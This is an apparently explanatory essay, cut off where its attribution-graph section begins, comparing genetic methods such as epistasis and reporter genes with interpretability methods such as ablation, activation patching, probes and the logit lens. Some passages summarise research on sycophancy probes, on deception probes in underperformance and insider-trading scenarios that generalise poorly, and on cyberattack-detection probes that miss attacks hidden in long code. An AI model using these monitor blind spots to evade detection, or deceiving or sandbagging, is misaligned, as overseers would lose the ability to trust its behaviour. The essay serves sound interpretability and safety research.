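An older method uses double mutants to find out which of two genes acts first. It works when the single mutants have opposite defects. In the worm *C. elegans*, 131 cells normally die during development. Worms without the gene *ced-3* keep those cells, while in worms without *ced-9* cells die that should have lived, and the animals do not survive. Worms without either gene live:

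| Genes missing | Cells that should die | Cells that should live |
|---|---|---|
| None | Die | Live |
| *ced-9* | Die | Many die |
| *ced-3* | Live | Live |
| Both | Live | Live |

The double mutant resembles the *ced-3* mutant. Losing *ced-9* kills cells only if *ced-3* works, so *ced-9* must normally protect cells by keeping *ced-3* from killing them. Geneticists call it *epistasis* when one mutation masks the phenotype of another, and they conclude here that *ced-3* acts downstream of *ced-9*.

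The same observation can support the opposite order. Worms without *ced-1* fail to clear away the remains of dead cells. Worms lacking both *ced-1* and *ced-3* again resemble the *ced-3* mutant, since no cells have died and there is nothing to clear away. But here *ced-3* acts before *ced-1*. The order differs because *ced-9* and *ced-3* control a switch between life and death, whereas *ced-3* and *ced-1* carry out successive steps, and a missing early step hides the absence of a later one. A geneticist has to know which kind of process the genes belong to before inferring their order from the double mutant.

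Avery and Wasserman worked out the logic for switches in 1992. According to *Quantitative Epistasis Analysis and Pathway Inference from Genetic Interaction Data* (2011), they considered every combination of two mutations with and without an external signal, and assumed that the signal and both genes were either fully on or fully off. The method also requires a single, unbranched pathway and mutations that remove all of a gene's relevant function.

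Partial alleles, which reduce a gene's function without eliminating it, can make the result ambiguous. In worms, losing *let-23* prevents the vulva (the egg-laying opening) from forming, and losing *lin-15* produces extra ones. In 1987, researchers combined partial alleles of the two genes, and some of the double mutants had no vulva while others had extra ones. When later researchers used more severe mutations, every double mutant lacked a vulva.

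If both single mutants have the *same* defect, the double mutant usually has it too, whichever gene comes first. Geneticists can sometimes find the order by using an overactive allele. Worms that lose *let-23*, *let-60* or *lin-45* have no vulva, but worms with an overactive *let-60* have several. Removing *let-23* from the overactive *let-60* worms does not prevent the extra vulvas, but removing *lin-45* does. The signal therefore passes from *let-23* through *let-60* to *lin-45*.

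### Interactions between parts of a network

Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the interaction between two components by adding damages instead of multiplying fitnesses:

interaction = damage from removing both − damage from removing A − damage from removing B

One of their examples uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where GPT-2 small should prefer endings above 32. They scored the model by the average logit of the right endings minus that of the wrong ones. They mean-ablated MLP layers using averages over prompts whose starting year ended in 01, for which almost any ending is right.

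Ablating MLP1 lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517. If the two effects added up, ablating both would lower it by 0.891. Ablating both actually lowered it by 1.107, so the interaction is 1.107 − 0.891 = 0.216.

A geneticist would call this a *negative* interaction, because fitness measures health while the formula above measures harm. Converting the scores makes the correspondence exact. Since the score is a difference of logits, raising *e* to the power of its change gives a quantity that behaves like fitness, with the intact model at 1:

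- without MLP1: e^(−0.374) ≈ 0.69
- without MLP2: e^(−0.517) ≈ 0.60
- expected without both: 0.69 × 0.60 ≈ 0.41
- observed without both: e^(−1.107) ≈ 0.33

The doubly ablated model does worse than the multiplication rule predicts, as does a yeast strain with a negative interaction. A logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so adding damages to it is the same as applying the yeast geneticists' multiplication rule to that ratio. The match is less exact for other measures, such as accuracy.

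| Damage from removing both | Sign in the network formula | Geneticist's term | A common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than the sum | Positive | Negative interaction | Either part can do some of the other's work |
| Less than the sum | Negative | Positive interaction | One part depends on the other |

The result also changes the account of how GPT-2 does the task. Hanna and colleagues' 2023 study of this circuit described its early MLP layers largely as a chain in which each layer relies on earlier ones. In a pure chain, ablating an early layer already deprives later layers of some of their input, so ablating a later layer as well should do less further damage than ablating it alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern for MLP0 paired with each of the next three layers, with interactions between −0.286 and −0.391. MLP2, however, had positive interactions with both MLP1 and MLP3.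 It seems to duplicate some of what they do, which single ablations could not have revealed. The signs of the interactions stayed the same when the researchers replaced the ablated layers' activations with those from another prompt instead of an average.

### When removing more does less harm

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ablated groups of heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, replacing their outputs with those from a sentence containing three unrelated names. Replacing the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. In 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, replacing all the heads lowered it less than replacing the 26 did.

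The other 118 heads explain the difference. With the circuit intact, replacing them costs 1.44, so they help somewhat. With the circuit already gone, replacing them *raises* the logit difference by about 1.1, so they must have been pushing the damaged model towards the wrong name. The interaction between the two groups is

3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44 ≈ −2.5

Geneticists would call this suppression, a stronger form of positive interaction in which the double mutant is healthier than one of the single mutants. The result also means that whether the 118 heads are helpful or harmful depends on the state of the circuit.

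Tzanakakis and colleagues removed one extreme MLP row from each of 22 models in their census. When they removed pairs of rows, they found suppression and something like synthetic lethality. In DNABERT-2, a transformer trained on DNA, ablating one row raised the loss by 0.022 and ablating another raised it by 0.006. Ablating both raised it by 2.040, about 70 times the sum. When the researchers only halved the two rows' output, the interaction fell from 2.01 to 0.05. Partial loss can therefore hide a severe interaction, even though experiments with partial alleles found many in yeast.

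In SmolLM2-1.7B, Tzanakakis and colleagues ablated together two rows that had raised the loss by 287% and 2% when ablated separately. Ablating both raised it by only 2%, so removing the second row prevented nearly all the damage from removing the first. A bug that skipped the first ablation would produce the same result, so they repeated the measurements with a separate implementation and got identical values. They don't propose a mechanism. The two rows' weights point in broadly similar directions, which rules out the simplest version of the idea that the rows normally cancel each other out.

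### Noising and denoising

Interactions also explain why two common forms of activation patching can give different results for the same component. Both use a *clean* prompt, which the model answers correctly, and a *corrupted* prompt, which lacks a crucial detail. In *noising*, the researcher runs the clean prompt, replaces one component's activity with its activity on the corrupted prompt, and measures how far the score falls. Resample ablation is usually a form of noising. In *denoising*, or restorative patching, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt, replaces the component's activity with its activity on the clean prompt, and measures how far the score rises.

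Write Y(rest, part) for the score, with 1 for clean activity and 0 for corrupted:

noising = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)

denoising = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)

The component changes in the same way each time, but the rest of the network is in a different state. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the interaction formula again, with the component as A and everything that bypasses it as B:

denoising − noising = interaction between the part and the rest

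(Vaidyanathan and colleagues reverse the sign when they report this quantity for a single component.) A transformer always has such a bypass, because the residual stream carries earlier results past every head and MLP layer.

Two heads from the indirect-object circuit show how large the gap can be. L9H9, a name mover, scores 2.575 by denoising (first of 144 heads) and 0.294 by noising (twelfth). L5H5, an induction head, scores 0.020 by denoising (nineteenth) and 1.082 by noising (second).

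Vaidyanathan and colleagues credit Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) with tracing such gaps to the circuit's logic. Suppose the score is 1 if the network answers correctly and 0 otherwise. In an AND arrangement, the network needs clean activity from both A and B, while in an OR arrangement it needs it from at least one.

| Arrangement | Noising A | Denoising A | Noising both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
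| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |

Corrupting one part of an AND breaks it, and restoring only one part of a fully corrupted AND doesn't fix it. An OR still works with one part corrupted, and restoring one part is enough to fix it. L5H5 behaves like part of an AND, since detecting a repeated name is useless unless later heads act on it. L9H9 looks more like part of an OR.

This scheme covers only some cases. The head L10H7 pushes the model towards the wrong name, so its scores are negative (−1.614 by denoising and −1.249 by noising). Its interaction has the same sign as L5H5's, but L10H7 is not one of two parts required for the right answer. Here the sign means the head does less harm when the rest of the network is working normally.

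The gap depends on the prompts as well as the component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that it disappears if the later layers respond linearly to the changes, and that its maximum size shrinks as the clean and corrupted activations get closer. In GPT-2 small, noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically (correlation 0.996) on a task where the two prompts differed only in whether a word was singular or plural. On the indirect-object task, with three new names in the corrupted prompts, the correlation was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

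Choosing very similar prompts makes the two methods agree, but it can also hide important heads. When the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, it still contains a repeated name, and noising ranks none of the four induction heads in the top 26. Researchers who test their methods on artificial transformers may not notice the problem, because the interaction was essentially zero for every component in 99 of 129 existing small programs compiled into transformer weights for benchmarking.

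### Necessary or sufficient for what?

Noising tests whether a component is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient, but each result holds only for the state the rest of the network was in during the test. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer (an OR), denoising one restores the answer when both are corrupted, but noising one has little effect while the other is intact. If both are needed (an AND), noising either one removes the answer, and denoising one doesn't restore it while the other is corrupted. A component can therefore contribute to the answer even if noising it has little effect, and it may depend on other components even if noising it has a large effect.

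Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found a gap of this kind in the language model Gemma-2. They studied three styles of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, and looked for a few directions in the activations that distinguished each style from neutral behaviour. Adding eight of these directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift towards flattery, 86% of the shift towards friendly compliance and 40% of the shift towards avoiding conflict. Removing the directions from sycophantic runs had less than 7% of the effect of erasing the whole layer's activity.

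Jain and colleagues conclude that the network represents these styles redundantly. This is plausible, but their removal test changed only the last token position in one layer. The persona instructions came earlier in the prompt, and later layers could still attend to those positions and recover the information. The test therefore shows that the model didn't need the directions at that one place, but leaves open whether it needs them at all.

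The word "sufficient" is also more misleading in denoising than in a genetic rescue. A restored gene still has to do its job inside the mutant's cells, whereas copying L9H9's clean output into a corrupted run supplies a finished result. L9H9 produced that output with help from the induction and S-inhibition heads on the clean prompt, and could not have produced it from the corrupted prompt. The high denoising score therefore shows that L9H9's *output* is enough to favour the right name, but not that the head is enough to find it.

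### How many pairs researchers can test

GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs. Testing each pair on 1,000 prompts takes about 10 million short runs, a modest computation for so small a model. Testing every pair is easier here than in yeast, where geneticists have to grow each double mutant.

The advantage disappears when the units are learned features. A dictionary of 30 million features contains about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs, and testing each once at 1,000 pairs per second would take more than 14,000 years. Most features are inactive on any given prompt, and setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing, so a researcher could test only the active ones. If 1,000 were active, that would leave 499,500 pairs. But the results would apply only to that prompt and would miss any feature that the first ablation activated.

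Measuring pairs may not be enough either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the damage from removing a group equals the sum of the individual damages plus a separate interaction term for every subset of two or more. With 144 heads there are about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. How much the larger subsets matter has to be measured, and Tzanakakis and colleagues have partly done so for ten rows of DNABERT-2. They fitted one model that gave each row its own effect and another that also included all 45 pairs, then predicted the results of ablating new combinations. The first model explained 58% of the variation and the second explained 79%, leaving about a fifth unexplained.

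Once researchers have a table of pairs, they could group heads by their interaction profiles, as yeast geneticists group genes, without looking at what the heads do. They could then check whether the groups match known functions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results for the four S-inhibition heads are encouraging. All 36 of these heads' pairings with the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads had negative interactions, and all eight of their pairings with the two heads that favour the wrong name had positive ones.

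### Whether double ablation can order components

Geneticists use epistasis because a cell does not come with a list of which gene acts first. A transformer does. Within one run, information at a given token passes through the layers in a fixed order, so a head in layer 5 can affect one in layer 8 and never the reverse. Khemais makes use of this asymmetry in analysing a head and the MLP layer that follows it. Ablating the head changes the MLP layer's input, but ablating the MLP layer cannot change what the head has already done. (When a model writes a long text, its late layers do influence its early ones indirectly, through the words it has already produced.)

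The fixed order shows which influences are possible, but not which ones the network uses. Double ablation can help identify these. The strongest negative interaction among the 36 pairs, −0.503, was between the induction head L5H5 and the S-inhibition head L8H6, as expected if the later head used the earlier one's output. But two heads that never affect each other would also interact negatively if a third component required both. The AND table above is the same whether A feeds B or both feed something else. Geneticists have a similar difficulty when two mutants share a defect.

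The closest network counterpart to the *ced-3* and *ced-9* experiment needs two heads with opposite effects. Removing L8H6 lowers the logit difference by 1.214, and removing L10H7 raises it by 1.249. The interaction between them is 0.630, so removing both lowers the logit difference by

1.214 − 1.249 + 0.630 = 0.595

If one effect masked the other, this figure would be close to either 1.214 or −1.249. It falls well between them, so the rule for ordering genes can't be used to order these heads. Without L8H6, L10H7 does about half as much harm as usual, which suggests that it gets some of its information from L8H6 and the rest elsewhere. Avery and Wasserman's rules assume that each part is fully on or fully off and that the parts act in a single pathway, and these heads meet neither condition.

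A network allows a more direct test. After ablating L8H6, a researcher can measure how much L10H7's output changes, if at all. The ablation must have caused any change, because everything else about the run is the same. Biologists can similarly measure one gene's expression after deleting another, but they have to allow for the time the cell has had to respond and for the possibility that the two genes regulate each other.

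## Reporter genes and probes: reading out a hidden state

Biologists attach reporter genes to regulatory sequences to see when a gene is active in a healthy animal, and interpretability researchers train probes on activations to see what information an intact network holds while it processes a text. Removing a part shows what goes wrong without it, but neither of these things. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods at length, so this comparison starts with how each one works.

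### Building a reporter

A regulatory sequence controls the gene beside it, and it will usually control a different gene that a researcher puts in the same place. To find out where a worm gene is active, a researcher can

1. copy the stretch of DNA in front of the gene, which usually contains much of its regulatory sequence,
2. join the copy to the coding sequence of a protein that is easy to detect,
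3. put the combined DNA into worms, and
4. look for the protein in their cells.

If a worm cell contains the proteins that switch on the original gene, those proteins also attach to the copied sequence, and the cell makes the reporter's product. One popular product is green fluorescent protein (GFP), a jellyfish protein that glows green under blue light. An older one is the enzyme that *E. coli* needs to digest lactose, encoded by the gene *lacZ*. Researchers supply a compound that this enzyme turns blue.

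GFP has no natural connection with the worm gene. Ronai (2023) points out in *How molecular techniques are developed from natural systems* that the geneticist makes the method specific by choosing where to put the DNA.

Hirani, Westenberg and colleagues (2013) distinguish two reporter designs in *A simplified counter-selection recombineering protocol for creating fluorescent protein reporter constructs*. A *transcriptional* reporter, like the one above, shows whether the regulatory sequence is active. In a *translational* reporter, the researcher fuses the fluorescent protein to the gene's own protein, so the glow can also show where in the cell that protein goes.

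The two designs can give different results if a cell copies a gene into RNA but makes little protein from it. *Expression of the ISPpu9 transposase of Pseudomonas putida KT2440* describes both kinds of *lacZ* fusion for a bacterial gene whose regulation involves two small RNAs and the folding of the gene's own RNA. Such regulation mostly acts after the cell has made the RNA, so a transcriptional reporter alone could fail to detect it.

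### When the glow misleads

A reporter responds only to the DNA that the researcher included. Some regulatory sequences lie far from their genes, and a reporter without them may stay dark in cells where the gene is active. Hirani and colleagues reduce this risk by using pieces of worm DNA 35,000 to 40,000 letters long, compared with about 5,000 for the average worm gene. They insert the DNA encoding the fluorescent protein into a gene near the middle of each piece.

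The product's lifetime matters too. If GFP has a half-life of 24 hours in a certain cell, the cell still has 84% of its glow six hours after the gene switches off. With a version of GFP that has a half-life of two hours, it would have 12.5%. The stable version builds up, which makes weak activity easier to see but makes it harder to tell when activity stops.

A reporter's expression can also depend on where it inserts in the genome. If a chromosome rearrangement moves the fly gene *white* next to tightly packed DNA, the gene is intact but many cells fail to express it, so the fly's eyes are mottled red and white. A reporter inserted in such a region can be silenced for the same reason. Researchers therefore compare several independent insertions, or put every reporter at the same site.

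The reporter's product causes smaller problems. BCcampus' *Investigating Gene Function Part 2*, a textbook chapter, warns that the product must stay in the cell that made it, and that many tissues glow on their own. Hirani and colleagues found that one of their fusion proteins unexpectedly clumped. They also compared two reporters that encoded the same red protein with different DNA sequences, and one was consistently brighter. *N-terminal fusion length* joined GFP to the first 45 to 180 bases of four genes and found that the length of the piece affected how accurately the glow measured a regulatory sequence.

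A biologist can list the physical causes of these errors in advance and test for most of them. The biologist also knows which sequence the reporter responds to, because someone inserted it.

### Training a probe

A linear probe adds up a network's activations with a set of weights and converts the sum into a probability. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, train probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For a text of *n* tokens, the simplest version computes

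score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

p = σ(score + b)

where xⱼ is the activation vector at token *j* in one layer, *w* and *b* are the probe's own weights, and σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher collects texts with known labels *y* (1 for an attack, 0 otherwise), records the network's activations on them, and adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce the average of

loss = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

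The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. The researcher then tests the probe on texts from outside the training set.

Training a probe favours any direction in the activations that helps predict the labels, whatever its role in the rest of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that relies on word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

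### A probe that is right for the wrong reason

Suppose a network has to continue phrases such as "The key to the cabinet" with "is" or "are". It relies on the number of the subject ("key") and ignores the number of the nearest noun ("cabinet"). One activation, *h*, is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. A researcher trains a probe on *h* to predict whether the *nearest noun* is plural, using 1,000 phrases:

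| Subject | Nearest noun | Phrases | *h* | Probe's answer for the nearest noun | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 450 | −1 | Singular | 450 |
| Plural | Plural | 450 | +1 | Plural | 450 |
| Singular | Plural | 50 | −1 | Singular | 0 |
| Plural | Singular | 50 | +1 | Plural | 0 |

Training sets *w* to ln 9 ≈ 2.2 and *b* to 0, so the probe gives its answer a probability of 0.9. It will be right 90% of the time on new phrases of the same kind. But the network never uses the nearest noun's number, and in this example *h* doesn't even encode it. The probe is reading the subject's number, which matches the nearest noun's in 90% of the phrases.

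Testing on the 100 phrases where the two nouns differ would expose the error, because the probe gets all of them wrong. But a researcher would only think of this test if they already suspected that the probe was tracking the subject. It is much harder to list everything that might correlate with a property like "deceptive" or "true".

### Comparing the controls

| Purpose | For a reporter | For a probe |
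|---|---|---|
| Measure the signal that would appear anyway | Leave out the regulatory sequence | Use random labels or an untrained network |
| Check that the signal follows the intended state | Measure the original gene's RNA or protein | Test on texts where correlated properties differ |
| Find out whether the state matters | Delete the regulatory sequence from the genome | Remove the probed information from the activations |

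The *lacZ* gene in the *Pseudomonas* vector has no promoter, the sequence where a cell starts copying a gene. If researchers insert nothing in front of it, any colour must come from the surrounding DNA or the cell itself, so they can measure this background and subtract it.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a similar baseline for probes in 2019. In a *control task*, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels are unrelated to grammar or meaning, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task *selectivity*. Measuring selectivity works well against probes powerful enough to learn the task by themselves, but it would not have caught the error with the cabinet. A probe that reads a single number can't memorise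 random labels, so it would score about 50% on the control task and have a high selectivity of 40 points.

An untrained network gives a different baseline. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, generated pairs of numbers and passed them through a network with random weights. Once the network had about 100 units, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly, as it could from a trained network. Given enough random mixtures of the two numbers, some weighted sum of the mixtures will usually recover each one. Other methods have failed similarly. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, many techniques for highlighting the parts of an image that matter to a network produced almost the same picture after researchers randomised the network's weights.

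To remedy this, Kutluozen and colleagues reverse the probe and measure how much of the activity the two numbers can predict. The two numbers accounted for about 20% of the variation in the random network's activity and 99% in a trained network. In a network trained without a penalty on large weights, they accounted for 78%, although the ordinary probe still worked perfectly. Real vision models fell between the extremes. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) also proposes a reversed probe. In one speech model, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but we can't tell from those figures which of the two shapes the activity more.

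Even a reversed probe doesn't measure how much the network uses a direction, because later layers can depend heavily on one that accounts for little of the variation. More fundamentally, *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that the complete input constrains a deterministic network's activations, so they can't hold information that the input lacks. Probing can at most show that the network has made some information easier to read. A reporter gene is more informative in this respect, because the state of a cell is rarely recorded anywhere else.

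### Deleting what the readout found

Researchers can test whether a network uses some information by removing it. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues trained a probe, erased the direction it relied on, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer find the property. They then measured how much the network's word predictions had worsened. According to Hu and colleagues' summary of the results, a probe's accuracy does not necessarily correspond to how much the information matters. Also in 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found that networks can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require.

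Removing a direction is a stronger test than measuring a probe's accuracy, but it can also mislead. In the cabinet example, erasing *h* would reduce the network's choice between "is" and "are" to chance. A researcher who trusted the probe would conclude that the network depends on the number of the nearest noun, when the erased direction carried the number of the subject.

Geneticists who delete a regulatory sequence have a similar worry, because the deletion might also affect a neighbouring gene. *Differential Etv2 threshold requirement for endothelial and erythropoietic development* describes a way to check. Deleting an enhancer (a sequence that raises expression) of the mouse gene *Etv2* from both chromosomes reduced the gene's expression by about 60%, yet the mice seemed normal. Embryos died if one chromosome lacked the enhancer and the other lacked *Etv2* itself. If the enhancer's effect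 on another gene had caused these deaths, the mice missing both copies of the enhancer should have fared even worse. They seemed healthy, so the deaths probably came from too little *Etv2*. The matching check in the toy network would be to change "cabinet" to "cabinets" and confirm that *h* stays the same.

The healthy *Etv2* mice also show that an active sequence can be dispensable. *Regulatory modules mediating the complex neural expression patterns of the homeobrain gene* cites a study of mouse limb development in which deleting any one of ten enhancers had no visible effect, but deleting pairs did. *Dissection of the Fgf8 regulatory landscape by in vivo CRISPR-editing* found extensive redundancy among enhancers in the limb, even in mice with only one working copy of *Fgf8*. A reporter attached to any of these enhancers might glow in exactly the right place, but that would not show that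 the enhancer is necessary.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) found something comparable in tiny transformers that complete strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). Probes could estimate how deeply nested each position was, but removing the directions for depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking one attention link, from a closing bracket to the opening bracket it had to match, reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4 points.

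In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues intervened at the point where the attention head reads the residual stream, and found that the directions for depth and distance helped determine where the head attended. The network apparently uses this information but can do without it, which neither the probe nor the first removal could have shown.

### Active genes that don't matter, and the reverse

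Geneticists have tested whether a gene's activity reflects its importance across most of a genome. Birrell, Brown and colleagues (2002), in *Transcriptional response of Saccharomyces cerevisiae to DNA-damaging agents*, examined the common assumption that the genes a cell switches on after an injury help it survive. They exposed yeast to two kinds of radiation and two damaging chemicals, recorded which genes became more active, and used 4,627 deletion strains to find the 100 genes that mattered most for surviving each treatment.

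Half an hour after ionising radiation, 689 yeast genes were at least twice as active as before. Only 12 of them were among the 100 genes that mattered most for survival, and about 11 would be expected by chance. The other treatments gave similar results. Birrell and colleagues suggest that yeast already has enough of its repair enzymes before the damage occurs. Deleting genes one at a time would miss the importance of any gene that has a backup, so some of the 689 may help more than these results indicate. Still, a reporter attached to one of them would correctly show that radiation switches the gene on, but would be almost no evidence that the gene protects the cell.

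*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compares probes with activation patching in networks that count objects in images. It found that, at the objects' positions in the last layer, probes could read the count but patching no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching at those positions changed the answer, but probes could recover little about the count. The last-layer result resembles the problem with long-lived GFP. The residual stream carries earlier results forward unless a later layer overwrites them, so information can remain readable after it stops affecting the answer.

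### How far probes generalise

In any tissue, a reporter's immediate meaning is that the sequence it reports on is active there. The meaning of a probe's output depends on the texts used to train it, and studies from 2026 mostly find that probes generalize poorly to other kinds of text.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used role-playing scenarios to train a probe to detect deception in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the same kind of ranking score as in the Geneformer tests, where guessing gives 0.5, the probe scored 0.87 and 0.71 on two sets of scenarios about insider trading and 0.61 on a set about deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on these new scenarios scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the model's activations did contain the information needed to detect deception. The original probe had apparently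 relied on surface features of the role-playing texts.

They also found 8 to 15 directions on which a probe trained only on role-playing did nearly as well as one trained on the new scenarios. But choosing those directions required labelled examples from the new scenarios. When a language model instead picked directions by how general their descriptions sounded, those directions closed 78% of the gap on one insider-trading set but only 25% on underperformance.

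Other cases follow the same pattern. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that early probes for truth failed on inputs as simple as negated sentences. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for language learners' proficiency lost 37.9% of their performance on new collections of texts, apparently because they had relied on language and topic. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes could separate a model's correct answers from its wrong ones within each dataset, but the relationship between activations and correctness changed across datasets.

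Kramár and colleagues' simplest probe missed 14% of short attack requests but 99% of those buried in huge amounts of code, probably because it averaged scores across all tokens. If 100 tokens score +5 each and 900,000 score −1, the average is still almost exactly −1. Similarly, a biologist who grinds up a whole organ to measure *lacZ* activity could miss a few very active cells. A probe that used the highest-scoring tokens instead missed only 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts. One that averaged over short windows missed 3% and flagged 1.2%, even though it was trained only on short texts. Google has deployed probes informed by this work.

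Some probe directions transfer across domains. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports that the direction separating human from machine writing is broadly the same in most of the domains tested.

Reporters have this problem too when biologists use them as signs of something else. A reporter for a gene that responds to radiation may also glow after chemical damage, and Birrell and colleagues caution that gene activity is a poor guide to the kind of damage a cell has suffered. Inferring that a cell has been irradiated because a sequence is active relies on a correlation, much as using a probe does.

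### Closer matches

| Method | Where its specificity comes from | Fitted to labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter gene | The DNA that the researcher puts beside it | No |
| Antibody staining | The shape of the antibody | No, but researchers select it for binding the target |
| Gene-expression classifier | Labelled samples | Yes |
| Probe | Labelled texts | Yes |
| Learned feature | Recurring patterns in the activations | No, researchers name it afterwards |
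| Logit lens | The network's own output weights | No |

Antibody staining resembles probing more than a reporter gene does in one respect: it detects something already present instead of adding a gene. Some antibodies also bind other proteins of a similar shape, just as a probe may respond to a property correlated with the one it is meant to detect. A good control is to stain tissue from a knockout that lacks the protein, where any remaining colour must be a false positive. The equivalent for a probe would be to test it on texts that lack the property but keep everything correlated with it, and those are hard to write.

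The closest biological match for a probe is probably a classifier trained on gene activity. Birrell and colleagues mention that researchers use gene activity profiles to classify tumours and predict how patients will fare. Such a classifier can be useful even if it includes no gene that drives the disease, just as Kramár and colleagues' probes can catch attacks whether or not Gemini uses the same information. Hu and colleagues compare probing with brain decoding, where researchers can read the category of a seen object from many visual areas, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

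Learned features aren't fitted to a label, though the researcher can still misname them. Finding a feature doesn't show that the model uses it, either. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found in *Decodability is Not Causality* that the features most closely aligned with a probe for truth need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

The best match for a reporter is the *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The researcher takes the step that turns the last residual-stream vector into logits and applies it to the vector from an earlier layer:

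lens scores at layer ℓ = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, norm is the network's final normalisation, and W_U is its output matrix. For "the capital of France is", the lens might rank an unrelated word highest at an early layer and "Paris" highest at a later one. The lens needs no training because it decodes the hidden state with the network's own weights, as a reporter gene relies on the cell's own proteins.

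The lens therefore also misses information that a later layer has yet to convert into a preference for some word, much as a reporter gene stays dark without the right regulatory sequence. A clear reading does not prove that the information affects the answer, since later layers may cancel it. Sharma and colleagues make this point about the logit lens and rely on ablation instead.

A probe and the logit lens can give different answers even when applied to the same vector. In one setting, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on a model's final-layer activity in cases where the model had answered wrongly. The probe identified the right answer 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. At that layer the logit lens returns the model's own output, which was wrong in all these cases. The probe picked up information that the network's output weights had missed,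 and a method that depends on the system's own machinery could not have found it there.

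## Pathway diagrams and circuit graphs: what the arrows mean

Biologists use knockouts, double mutants and reporters to study one or two genes at a time. To explain how a signal produces its effect, they combine the results of many such experiments in a pathway diagram, with molecules as nodes and influences as arrows. Interpretability researchers draw similar diagrams of neural networks. One kind, the attribution graph, shows how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt.

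### What a pathway arrow rests on

Double mutants put three of the worm's vulva genes in the order *let-23*, *let-60*, *lin-45*. Textbooks draw a longer chain for the proteins that these and other genes encode:

| Arrow | What happens |
|---|---|
| LIN-3 → LET-23 | A signal protein from a nearby cell binds to a receptor on the cell's surface |
| LET-23 → LET-60 | The receptor, through two go-between proteins, switches LET-60 on |
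| LET-60 → LIN-45 | LET-60 binds LIN-45 and helps to activate it |
| LIN-45 → MEK-2 | LIN-45 attaches phosphate groups to MEK-2, which activates it |
| MEK-2 → MPK-1 | MEK-2 does the same to MPK-1, which then changes gene expression |

These arrows look alike on the page but rest on different kinds of evidence. Worm geneticists worked out much of the order from mutants. Biochemists got much of the evidence for binding and for phosphate groups by studying the mammalian versions of the proteins in cultured cells and test tubes. An arrow based on mutants can also skip steps. Double mutants show that *let-23* acts before *let-60*, but the result would be the same if five proteins acted between them instead of two.

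Pooling results in this way assumes that the pathway works similarly in all the cells studied, which is sometimes false. LET-23 also helps the worm ovulate, but there it acts through a different chemical messenger and does not need LET-60. Pathways can also interfere with each other, which biologists call *crosstalk*. In cultured muscle, a protein from a neighbouring growth pathway inhibits the mammalian version of LIN-45 in mature cells but not in their precursors, so a diagram that includes this inhibition is wrong for the precursors.

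*Half dozen of one, six billion of the other* (2015), a perspective article by systems biologists, questions whether cells contain separable pathways at all. One example is the pathway that forms the gut in worm embryos. Early experiments suggested that the gene *elt-2* was the gut's "master regulator", but worms without it still form something close to a gut. Removing the related gene *elt-7* as well does far more damage, yet some well-formed gut cells remain among the defective ones. After almost 20 years of work, geneticists knew the pathway had more members but had not identified them.

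The article also describes a 1990s experiment in which Adrian Thompson let an electronic circuit of 100 elements evolve until it could distinguish a low tone from a high one. He then fixed the output of every element that didn't affect the circuit's performance. Five of the elements that still mattered had no wired connection to the rest of the circuit, so they presumably acted through physical effects that a circuit diagram leaves out. By contrast, a transformer's weights and the order of its operations specify everything that can affect its output, so if an influence is missing from a graph of a transformer, the researchers' method left it out.

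### How researchers make an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method that Lindsey and colleagues applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku:

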